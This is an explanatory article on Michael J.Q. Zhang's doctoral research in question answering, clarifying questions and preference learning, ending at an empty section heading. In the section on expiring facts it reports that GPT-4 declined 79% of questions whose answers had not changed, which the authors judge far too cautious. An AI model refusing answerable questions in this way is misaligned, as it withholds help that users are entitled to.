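# Michael J.Q. Zhang: doctoral research at UT Austin and NYU, from question answering to preference learning

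## Education, internships and the move from Texas to New York

Michael J.Q. Zhang is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. He began a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2020 under Eunsol Choi and transferred with her to New York University (NYU) in 2024. He first studied questions whose right answer depends on when or where someone asks them. He then worked on language models that ask users what they meant, and later on the frequent disagreements among people paid to judge which model response is better.

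Zhang lists sixteen papers in his CV, the latest from 2025. He is first author of five, and Choi co-authored all five and eight others. In NLP the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has usually supervised it, so the order of names is a fair but imperfect guide to who led a project.

### Seattle, San Francisco and Lisbon

Zhang studied computer science and engineering at the University of Washington from 2016 to 2020, with Noah A. Smith as his adviser. From June 2016 to August 2017 he was also a data scientist at Legalist, a San Francisco start-up that went through Y Combinator's summer 2016 accelerator program. In 2018 he won a scholarship for JSALT, a summer workshop on speech and language technology. He was a teaching assistant for machine learning in 2019 and for Yejin Choi's NLP course in early 2020. Yejin Choi had co-advised the doctorate of Zhang's later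 adviser, also named Choi, at the same university. Five years after the course, Yejin Choi was one of Zhang's co-authors.

Two papers come from his undergraduate years. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2018) addresses a common complaint about neural networks that sort inputs into categories, which is that they give the user a label and a probability but no reason for either. Dallas Card, then at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work. Such networks normally end in a layer that turns raw scores into probabilities, and the three researchers removed it. Their network places every input at a point in a space of few dimensions and compares a new input with all the training examples there. An example at distance d gets the weight exp(−d²), so distant examples count for almost nothing. The probability of a label is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples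 with that label.

A user who doubts a prediction can therefore look up the examples behind it. The distances also show when a new input resembles nothing in the training data, and the classifier can then decline to label it. Card and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy from the change. They conceded that the explanation is incomplete, since it is still hard to tell why the network put two particular examples close together.

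The other paper came from Unbabel, a translation company in Lisbon where Zhang interned with André F.T. Martins from June to September 2019. *Document-level Neural MT* (Lopes, Farajian and colleagues, 2020) compared translation systems that take in the surrounding document and not just one sentence at a time. This context matters for words like "it", which can become a masculine or a feminine pronoun in French depending on a noun that may be two sentences back. António Lopes of Unbabel led the study and Zhang was fourth of five authors, so the paper is weak evidence of a research program of his own. Ambiguity in language did later become part of his research, and *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) cites the Unbabel paper among earlier studies of it.

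### The doctorate in Austin

Zhang spent the summer of 2020 as a research intern with Microsoft's Dynamics 365 AI Research group, where he worked with Yu Cheng, Zhe Gan and Jingjing Liu. None of the three is a co-author on any paper in his CV. He then started at Texas, in the same year that Choi joined the faculty. She had earned her doctorate at the University of Washington and spent a year as a visiting researcher at Google AI, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. Zhang was the teaching assistant for her graduate NLP course in his first term.

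*SituatedQA*, the first paper Zhang and Choi wrote as sole authors, won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2021 at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. Zhang also worked on four papers with Yasumasa Onoe and Greg Durrett about what information language models contain on people, places and things, and whether the models can absorb new facts about them. Onoe, a doctoral student whom Choi and Durrett advised jointly, led the first three, and Shankar Padmanabhan, an undergraduate, led the fourth. Hung-Ting Chen, then a master's student, led a paper with Zhang and Choi on sources that contradict one another. Outside research, Zhang taught in a computer science outreach program for high school students.

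On his older UT Austin homepage, Zhang explains that he decided in 2021 to publish with his middle initials because many researchers are called Michael Zhang. Some bibliographies still list his papers up to 2023 under "Michael Zhang", so a search for either form of the name finds only part of his work.

From June to December 2022 he was a student researcher at Google Research in San Francisco, where Jeremy R. Cole and Bhuwan Dhingra mentored him. Dhingra was then both a research scientist at Google and an assistant professor at Duke University. In 2023 he published two papers with both mentors, each led by Cole. *DiffQG* is about automatically writing questions that capture how a fact has changed, and *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* is about when a model should decline to answer because it cannot be sure what the questioner wanted. Of all his internships, this one was closest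 to the subject of his doctorate.

### The transfer to NYU

Choi moved from a faculty position at UT Austin to NYU in 2024. The Courant Institute, which houses computer science at NYU, introduced her as an assistant professor of computer science and data science in *Welcome Courant's Newest Faculty Members (AY 2024-25)*. She holds the post jointly at Courant and the Center for Data Science.

Zhang went with her. His CV marks the Texas entry "Transferred to NYU" and lists Choi as adviser under both universities, so the two entries describe a single doctorate. It gives only the year of the transfer. The clarifying-question paper spans the transfer. In it, Zhang and colleagues list both universities as affiliations, thank the NLP community at Texas, and credit a Texas research group where part of the work took place. They also note that Zhang and Choi did some of the work while visiting the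 Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, a research center in Berkeley. The visit does not appear in the CV, and the paper gives no date for it.

In the summer of the move, from June to September 2024, Zhang was back in Seattle as a research intern at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, where he worked with Valentina Pyatkin. She is the last author of the study of disagreement among annotators that Zhang led, a first version of which came out that October.

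*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists four of its nine authors as affiliated with the chipmaker NVIDIA: Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong, Olivier Delalleau and Yejin Choi. Zhang's listed affiliation is NYU, and his CV includes no job at NVIDIA. NVIDIA had released one of the two datasets that the study reexamines, which probably explains why its researchers took part.

Also in 2024, Zhang and Choi were two of the seven organizers of the first Workshop on Towards Knowledgeable Language Models (KnowLLM). It met at that year's ACL conference, although the CV places it at EMNLP. In spring 2025 he was again Choi's teaching assistant, this time at NYU. Zhang was second author and Choi last author on two papers from that year, whose first authors were Victor Wang and Yuhan Liu. This order often means that an experienced student is helping to guide a project.

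Choi's plans suggest that this work will continue at NYU with or without Zhang. The Courant Institute's *Eunsol Choi Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025) reports that she received a US National Science Foundation grant for language systems that can handle ambiguous questions, changing answers and outdated sources. Zhang's papers with her address much the same problems.

Zhang was a doctoral student from 2020 onward and held no faculty post in those years. All the university teaching in his CV is as an assistant on other people's courses. He gives spring 2026 as the end of his NYU degree, but the newest papers in the CV are from 2025, so the date may be a forecast. He lists no dissertation or later job. His last confirmed position is therefore doctoral student at NYU, and whether he finished on schedule is unconfirmed.

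### Language models, question answering and reward models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. This takes some knowledge of the world, since a model that can finish the sentence "The capital of France is" has in some sense stored the fact. Question answering (QA) is the task of answering a question correctly, using either this stored knowledge or retrieved documents. Several of Zhang's papers draw on NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. According to Zhang and colleagues, up to five annotators, people paid to label data, looked for the answer to each question in Wikipedia. Researchers then check whether a system's answer matches one of theirs. This method is simple and inexpensive, but it works poorly for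 a question like "Who won the last World Cup?"

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that anyone could check against a list, so developers ask annotators to compare responses instead. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and records which is better, and sometimes by how much. That record is a preference label. Developers use many thousands of such labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. In the most common design, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person will prefer response A to response B:

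P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the labels as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues explain that when several annotators label the same pair, developers normally keep only the majority's choice. Developers then tune the language model to write responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model takes the annotators' place during tuning, so any mistake it has learned about what people want can pass into the language model.

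## Questions whose answers change with time and place, 2020 to 2023

"Who won the last World Cup?" is a context-dependent question, one whose correct answer depends on when or where someone asks it. In *SituatedQA*, which won the EMNLP award, Zhang and Choi (2021) measured how common such questions are and how badly QA systems of the time handled them. The group's papers over the next two years mostly dealt with answers that change over time, because the facts stored in a model go out of date.

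### SituatedQA

In the SituatedQA task, a system receives a question and a context, either a date or a place, and must return the answer that is correct in that context. For "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" the answer is Reggie Miller if the date is 2005 and Ray Allen if it is 2014. For "When was the last time states were created?" the answer is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. A second, easier task is to decide whether a question's answer depends on the date or place.

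Zhang and Choi built the dataset in three stages. In the first, three annotators read each question, taken from NQ-Open or one of three similar datasets, and voted yes, maybe or no on whether its answer depended on the date. Annotators voted the same way on whether the answers to other questions depended on place. Place-dependent questions were scarce because annotators of the original datasets had often rejected them as ambiguous, so Zhang and Choi made their own by deleting place names from NQ-Open questions.

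In the second stage, annotators looked up answers in a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021. For each time-dependent question, they wrote a short timeline of the current and previous answers, with the start and end dates of each. For each place-dependent question, they checked the original answer and added up to two more places with their answers. In the third stage, other annotators reviewed this work, except for the timelines meant only for training. They marked 70% of the answers about time and 85% of those about place as correct.

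The annotators labeled about 11,000 questions, 9,000 for time and 2,000 for place, and found 30–40% of them context-dependent, meaning that the answer held only for a particular time or place. That share is higher than in ordinary use because Zhang and Choi picked many questions with answers in Wikipedia tables, where facts change more often. For NQ-Open, a standard benchmark, they put the share at roughly 16.5%.

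A question counted as context-dependent if at least two of the three annotators voted yes. Zhang and Choi discarded questions with split votes or mostly "maybe" votes, which together made up 11% of the data. They describe most of the discarded questions as highly ambiguous and give the example "What are the measurements of a vintage oil can?" Another question, "when were electric trains introduced", split the annotators because it can validly be read as asking about the first electric trains anywhere or the first in one country.

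This was a reasonable way to build a test with one correct answer per context, but it removed many of the questions where a system would most need to find out what the user meant. Zhang later worked on that problem using clarifying questions. Zhang and Choi argued that context dependence and ambiguity are separate problems. People usually take a question to be about the here and now, so a context-dependent question can seem clear to them.

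### What the early systems got wrong

Zhang and Choi tested DPR, which searched Wikipedia for passages and took its answers from them, and BART, which answered without consulting documents. To check many researchers' assumption that newer documents would keep a system like DPR current, they separated questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018 from those whose answers had changed. Replacing DPR's 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2021 raised its accuracy on the changed questions only slightly, from 7.2% to 11.5%. With the 2021 copy, it answered 26.6% of the unchanged questions correctly.

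Search was part of the problem, since the correct answer appeared in the top 50 passages for 60% of the changed questions, compared with 78% of the unchanged ones. But DPR answered only 11.5% of the changed questions correctly, so it often retrieved a passage containing the new answer and still returned something else. Further training on recent questions and answers raised that score to 17.2%.

On questions whose answers depend on place, BART scored about 10 points lower for places that appeared fewer than five times in the dataset than for common ones. DPR lost only about 3 points, presumably because it could look up places that were rare in its training data. When the question didn't specify a place, both systems did best if the expected answer was the American one, although only 42 test questions had the United States as their context.

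The simplest remedy was to add context such as "in Tokyo" or "as of 2017" to the question. This raised DPR's score on place questions from 6.1% to 25.0%, but its score on time questions fell from 19.4% to 18.6%. Zhang and Choi answered 100 questions of each kind themselves and scored only 57% on time and 34% on place, partly because the scoring rejected correct answers written in a different format. The systems' low scores therefore exaggerate how often they were wrong.

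A collection that holds both old and new pages can also contradict itself. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) replaced the correct answer with a false one in half of the passages that contained it. A system that read 100 passages still gave the original answer about twice as often as the substitute, which suggests that it relied on its memory to choose between them. Its confidence in the correct answer fell in only about half of the cases, however many passages they altered. They then trained a second model to detect conflicts and withhold the answer, but training on one kind of conflict generalized poorly to others.

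### Predicting when a fact will expire

Temporal misalignment is the gap between when a model learned its facts and when it answers questions. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) showed how quickly this gap reduces accuracy. Of 322 SituatedQA questions, 48% had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. T5, a model that answers from memory, fell from 36.0% correct against the 2018 answers to 17.4% against the 2021 answers, and its confidence did not fall to match.

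Their remedy was to estimate how long each fact would last and to lower the system's confidence in facts that had probably expired. "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", for example, has a duration of four years. They took BERT, a small language model, and trained it to choose among 13 durations that ranged from seconds to centuries. The training examples came from a database of dated facts and from news sentences that mention how long something lasts. If m is the time since the system's training data ended and d is the duration of the fact, the new confidence is

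adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(d ≥ m)

Suppose a system is 80% confident in an answer that is three years old, and the duration model gives a 25% chance that such a fact lasts three years or more. The adjusted confidence is then 20%.

The duration model's estimates were within three years of the truth for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. The adjustment reduced calibration error, the typical gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131 for T5 (a 51% cut) and from 0.433 to 0.235 for DPR (46%). Zhang and Choi put the reduction at 50–60%, which is closer to the 56% and 60% achieved by an idealized version that had a list of the changed answers.

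Most of this gain came from lowering confidence overall. Subtracting the same amount from the confidence of every answer still reduced the error to 0.180 and 0.259. The original adjustment also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. For T5, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at about 77%, and for DPR it rose from 63% to 65%.

The duration estimates helped decide when to search. In one test, T5 answered first, and DPR searched the 2021 Wikipedia only if the fact was at least 50% likely to have changed. This combination searched on 46% of the questions and answered 20.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 19.6% when DPR searched every time. That difference is about three questions out of 322, so the main benefit was fewer searches.

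GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. Zhang and Choi considered this far too cautious. They acknowledged that their own method would stay confident in an old answer if a fact that usually lasts a decade changed after a year. They had also tested only one time gap, of three years.

### Adding new facts to a model

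A more ambitious solution is to put the new fact into the model. Someone first has to notice that the fact has changed. *DIFFQG* (Cole, Jain and colleagues, 2023) contains 759 question-answer pairs that capture such changes between two versions of a Wikipedia passage.

Yasumasa Onoe had already led work on two datasets that test what models can infer about entities, meaning particular people, places and things. *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains 13,000 true or false claims that combine facts with common sense, such as "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick". *Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains 35,000 fill-in-the-blank examples about 2,100 events, products and other entities. The examples are sorted by the year each entity first appeared, so researchers can test a model on entities newer than its training data.

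In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could draw conclusions from an inserted fact, where earlier work on model editing had mostly tested whether it could paraphrase the fact. They inserted a one-sentence definition, for instance that *Dracula* is a drama horror television serial, using either fine-tuning (ordinary further training) or one of two specialized editing methods. They then asked the model to complete "Dracula makes me feel" from a list that included "scared" and "athletic".

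On these easy multiple-choice items, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 34.1% to 57.7%, but it cut accuracy on other entities from 34.1% to 18.3%. None of the methods helped much on real sentences from *Entity Cloze By Date*, which were scored by perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the correct words a higher probability. Fine-tuning lowered it from 38.8 to 36.8, while placing the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. Fine-tuning did much better when the missing words also appeared in the definition, and Onoe and colleagues concluded that the models could reproduce an inserted fact but rarely reason from it.

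The prompt worked well, but a longer prompt costs more every time someone uses the model. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, looked for a way to get the same effect permanently. Their method has two steps:

1. A language model reads the definition and writes five short continuations that mention the entity.
2. Two copies of the model that needs the update process each continuation. The "teacher" has the definition in its prompt and the "student" does not. Training adjusts the student until its predictions for each word after the entity's name match the teacher's.

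Training reduces the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical. Words that the definition does not help predict therefore barely change the student. This probably explains why the method damaged other knowledge less than fine-tuning did. The results below are for GPT-Neo, with GPT-3.5 writing the continuations, and the perplexities come from a newer set of entities than the one Onoe and colleagues used.

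| Method | Accuracy on the new entity | Accuracy on other entities | Perplexity on real sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% | 28.5 |
| Distillation | 65.9% | 32.5% | 25.3 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 21.9 |

On real sentences, distillation achieved somewhat over half of the prompt's improvement. The same was true of LLaMA-2-7B, the largest model in the study, which fine-tuning made slightly worse. Padmanabhan and colleagues also inserted up to 150 entities at once, while MEMIT, a rival editing method, began to do harm beyond 25. But with many entities, GPT-Neo got worse on unrelated sentences and the slightly larger GPT2-XL did not, so the method's safety may depend on the model.

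### How current models handle time

Newer models have long since replaced all of these, and the scores are now of historical interest. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026), which sorts questions by how often their answers change, reports that language models still often rely on outdated knowledge.

A model can have learned a newer fact and still answer from an older one unless the question specifies a time. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the correct province for many addresses. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models in *ViAdminShift* and found at least 20 that had learned of the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, without a date, 14 of these models gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised the share to as much as 100%.

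The date's position also mattered. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province at least 68% of the time. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Nearly the same phrase had failed to help DPR and BART in 2021.

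Models that can read both the old and the new version of a page make a related mistake. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the date of its text and its supposed download date. Swapping only the download dates, which have no bearing on the answer, lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points in five models with publicly available weights. Telling the models to ignore those dates barely helped. The swap had only small effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the strongest models seem to have largely overcome this error.

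## Teaching models to ask what the user meant, 2022 to 2025

Adding a date or place to a question helps only when that is the missing information. "Who won the US Open?" can mean the men's or the women's tournament, and even a complete list of champions doesn't show which one the user means. SituatedQA left out many such ambiguous questions. Zhang's next papers dealt with how a model should respond to them, either by declining to answer or by asking the user what they meant.

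### Two reasons for not knowing

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied when a model should decline to answer. They separated uncertainty caused by lacking a fact from uncertainty about what the question means. Earlier research had focused on clear questions with unknown answers.

They measure confidence in an answer by having the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and calculating the share of attempts that give that answer. If eight of ten attempts at the US Open question give Novak Djokovic, his share is 80%. If the attempts split evenly between Djokovic and Coco Gauff, each has a share of 50%, and a cautious system would decline to answer.

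Cole and colleagues compared repetition with two older measures: the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and the model's response when asked whether that answer is right. Repetition was the most reliable across models of different sizes, with or without training to follow instructions. The improvement was larger on ambiguous questions than on fairly clear ones.

A model may give different answers across ten attempts because the question has several meanings or because the model never learned the fact. Counting the answers does not distinguish these cases, and in the second a clarifying question would only waste the user's time.

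### Deciding when to ask

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) divided the problem into three subtasks: deciding when to ask, choosing what to ask, and using the reply. They tested the first and third. For the second, they had GPT-3.5 write both the clarifying question and the user's reply after reading all the possible interpretations, so that a bad question would not affect the other tests. The results are therefore closer to a best case than to ordinary use.

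The replies usually helped. On English sentences with two possible French translations, GPT-3 ranked the intended translation higher 50.0% of the time without a clarification and 85.8% with one. On question answering, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8% when every interpretation counted equally, but only from 51.8% to 61.8% when the interpretations reflected what people had meant. The second gain is smaller because the model often guesses the usual meaning without help. For example, "She's from Boston" rarely refers to Boston, Georgia, and users would find it tiresome if a system checked every time.

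Zhang and Choi therefore asked for more than a yes or no on whether a request is ambiguous. A system must give each request a score for how much a clarification is likely to help, and they judged the scores in two ways:

- **Interaction budget.** The system may ask about a fixed share of requests, such as 10%, and picks those with the highest scores. Picking at random would achieve about 10% of the improvement that comes from clarifying everything.
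- **AUROC.** This is the chance that a random request that benefits from clarification scores higher than a random one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system 1.

Their own scoring method, IntentSim, measures how much the user's likely replies would vary. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question.
2. The same model plays the user and writes ten replies, with some randomness. It is a simulated user.
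3. A second model compares the replies in pairs. It does natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two replies count as equivalent if either follows from the other.
4. Equivalent replies form a group, and each group stands for one meaning. If reply A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together.
5. The score is the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the replies.

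If all ten replies agree, the entropy is zero. A split of nine to one gives −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit. In one example, the request is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" and the clarifying question is whether the user means awards or nominations. Four of five replies are "awards", which gives 0.72 bits. The method counts meanings, not answers, so uncertainty about the number of awards should not by itself produce a high score.

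IntentSim had the highest AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task. The table compares it with the best of three alternatives: the probability of the model's answer, the model's response when asked whether a follow-up question is needed, and the entropy of repeated answers.

| Task and model | IntentSim AUROC | Best alternative | Share of possible gain at a 10% budget, IntentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
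| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.512 | 0.547 | 13% |
| NLI, LLaMA-2 7B | 0.531 | 0.477 | 24% |
| NLI, LLaMA-2 13B | 0.544 | 0.526 | 14% |
| QA, GPT-3 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 17% |
| QA, LLaMA-2 7B | 0.501 | 0.532 | 6% |
| QA, LLaMA-2 13B | 0.570 | 0.552 | 11% |

These detectors are weak, and even the best score, 0.628, is much closer to guessing than to perfection. In that setting, the entropy of repeated answers gave identical accuracy at every budget tested. Zhang and Choi pointed out that ten replies allow only a few distinct entropy values, which leaves many requests tied.

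The final version of *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports the same scores but makes a narrower case, concentrating on when to ask. It adds a significance test, which three of the four leads pass. The one that fails is a lead of 0.018, which is odd because the lead of 0.003 passes. The preprint's abstract also included a claim of twice the gain of random selection at a 10% budget. The table supports that claim in only one of six settings, and the final abstract omits it.

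### Double-turn preference labels

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns* (ICLR 2025), Zhang and colleagues suspected that the usual preference labels train models never to ask what the user meant, which would make a method for deciding when to ask of little use. In May 2024, they gave three chatbots the request "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet assumed soccer, Gemini assumed American football, and none of them asked which sport the user meant.

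An annotator who compares single responses sees a complete answer next to a clarifying question, but not what the question would have led to. If the answer happens to fit the annotator's own reading of the request, it looks better. Language models used as judges also tend to rate clarifying questions lower.

Zhang, W. Bradley Knox and Choi proposed extending the comparison by one exchange. In double-turn labelling, each annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the model's next response and only then decides whether the conversation met the request. The label combines the judgments of several annotators who interpret the request differently.

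Suppose three users ask the football question, and one means soccer, one American football and one Australian football. A direct answer of "Cristiano Ronaldo" satisfies only the first user and scores 1/3. After the clarifying question "Which kind of football?", the model answers the first two users correctly but gets the Australian player wrong, so the question scores 2/3 and is preferred. If the question had led to only one right answer, the scores would tie, and the direct answer would be preferred because it saves the user a turn.

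All the annotators in the experiments were simulated. Zhang and colleagues took questions for which earlier annotators had found several answers and created one simulated user per answer. They trained each model to ask clarifying questions, using examples written by GPT-4. The model then wrote six candidate clarifying questions for each request, the simulated users replied, and a separate model answered. The clarifying questions that led to more correct answers became the preferred ones.

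The last step was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each score with β log(π/π₀), where π is the model's current probability of giving the response, π₀ is its probability before DPO, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Training thus makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable.

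The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels some of the NQ-Open questions as ambiguous and lists an answer for each reading. The measure was F1, which compares the system's set of answers with the expected set and penalizes both wrong and missing answers. These are the results with Llama 3 as the base model:

| System | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
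| Answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, standard reward model | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |

The standard reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses, and it made Llama 3 slightly worse. Double-turn labels improved Llama 3 by 5.0 points. They also gave the best overall score with Llama 2 and Gemma, where the standard reward model helped by 2.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. This is good evidence that it is better to judge a clarifying question by its outcome than by how it looks.

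Deciding when to ask was harder. Zhang and colleagues trained another version that could either ask or answer directly. With Llama 2, its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices and 59.0% for a separately trained classifier. With Llama 3, the figures were 54.0% for this version and 53.4% for the classifier. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model should ask about an ambiguity only if it could use the reply, so agreement with people is not the real aim. Their Llama 2 version had a slightly higher F1 than the classifier, 24.3 against 23.9.

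Even so, the selective version with Llama 3 scored only 29.1 while asking for clarification on 57% of the questions. By simple proportion, sending a random 57% to the system that always asks and the rest to the one that answers directly would score about 31.5. Combining both skills in one model seems to have lowered the score more than choosing when to ask raised it.

### Hints in the simulated replies

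GPT-4 simulated the user in these tests. It received the expected answer and was instructed to write a reply that pointed to the answer without stating it. If the answer appeared in the reply anyway, a filter discarded the reply and the question counted as a failure.

The filter checks only for the answer itself, so it misses hints. One test question was "How many islands are included in the federated states of micronesia?" The model asked which islands the user meant, and the simulated user replied that it meant all the islands and islets that make up the country. The model then gave the exact expected answer, "607 islands and islet", while a model that answered without asking had said 600. In another case, the reply "The individuals who won" revealed that the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize had more than one winner.

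The scores on unambiguous questions make this a serious concern. Clarification should do little for a question with one meaning, yet double-turn labels raised Llama 3's score by 5.3 points on unambiguous questions and 5.2 on ambiguous ones. Llama 2 and Gemma also gained at least as much on unambiguous questions as on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model recover correct answers in general. Hints could produce the same pattern, especially since training rewarded any question whose reply led to the right answer.

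Hints probably do not explain the whole gain. In two of the five examples Zhang and colleagues give for unambiguous questions, the reply said only that the user wanted the release date "on all platforms", which does not reveal the answer, and the model still corrected itself. Some of the labels are also doubtful. AmbigQA lists "Who is singing in the background of gold digger?" as unambiguous, although earlier annotators had given both Ray Charles and Jamie Foxx as answers. A test with real users, or with simulated users given the intended meaning but not the answer, would show how much of the gain remains without hints.

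### Feedback from real users

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that had drawn complaints, using either the complaint or the original request alone, and trained two small models on the results. Using the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Praise was also an unreliable guide, since some users gave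 it to encourage a model that was helping them with something harmful.

### Clarifying questions in 2026

Models still rarely ask for clarification unless told to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, the newest from GPT-4.1's generation. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When told simply to answer, they asked for clarification on at most about 5%. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

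In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), Baan, Aziz and colleagues combined the ideas behind Zhang's earlier papers. Their method samples ten responses to a question and shows them to the model, which then answers, asks for clarification or abstains. With the three prompts they tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to between 68.4% and 69.8%, and Qwen3-14B's from 40.1% to between 58.8% and 63.8%. These figures exclude questions on which the model abstained, and abstaining produced most of Qwen3's improvement.

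These results reflect the distinction that Cole and colleagues drew in 2023. Replacing ambiguous questions with clear ones raised Gemini's accuracy by almost ten points but raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's by less than one, because Qwen3-8B often lacked the needed fact even when the question was clear. Baan and colleagues report that models still have trouble distinguishing when to ask for clarification from when to abstain.

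In the most recent test, *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since overtaken by newer models, ambiguous questions, database queries and chart requests. They counted a conversation as clean if the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question. With no special instructions, 31.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations on AmbigQA were clean. Telling it to ask about any ambiguity cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but raised repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 and lowered the share of clean conversations to 24.6%.

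IntentSim made little difference to GPT-5.4. The share of clean conversations fell from 31.8% to 29.6% on AmbigQA and changed by less than a percentage point on the other two tasks. A prompt the researchers refined by reviewing 600 past conversations reached 39.5% on AmbigQA. For current models, detailed instructions on what is worth asking seem more useful than an entropy score, though about three in five conversations still had at least one misstep in the best result.

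Dutta and colleagues also found that ordinary simulated users sometimes leak hints or do part of the task. They built one that can reveal only items from a fixed list of the user's preferences, and otherwise tells the model to use its best judgment. With GPT-5 playing the user, the rate of disclosing too much was 1.7%, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary simulated user. Both rates are low, but all the requests in this test were ambiguous, so the rates don't measure how often a simulated user gives hints when the question was clear from the start, which is where double-turn labels are most in doubt.

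## Why annotators disagree and what reward models miss, 2024 to 2026

Double-turn labels allow for annotators who read a request differently, but every annotator in those experiments was simulated. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied how often real, paid annotators prefer opposite responses, why they do so, and whether models trained on their labels can detect the disagreement. The answers matter for pluralistic alignment, the aim that AI systems serve people with differing views and not only the majority.

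### The individual labels behind two datasets

The researchers used existing labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and collected no new ones. With the support of the datasets' creators, they released the individual judgments, which had previously been public only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and recorded a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the samples with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

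A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Diverging pairs were therefore less common in HelpSteer2, but a larger share of them involved strong disagreement. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

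### Ten causes of disagreement

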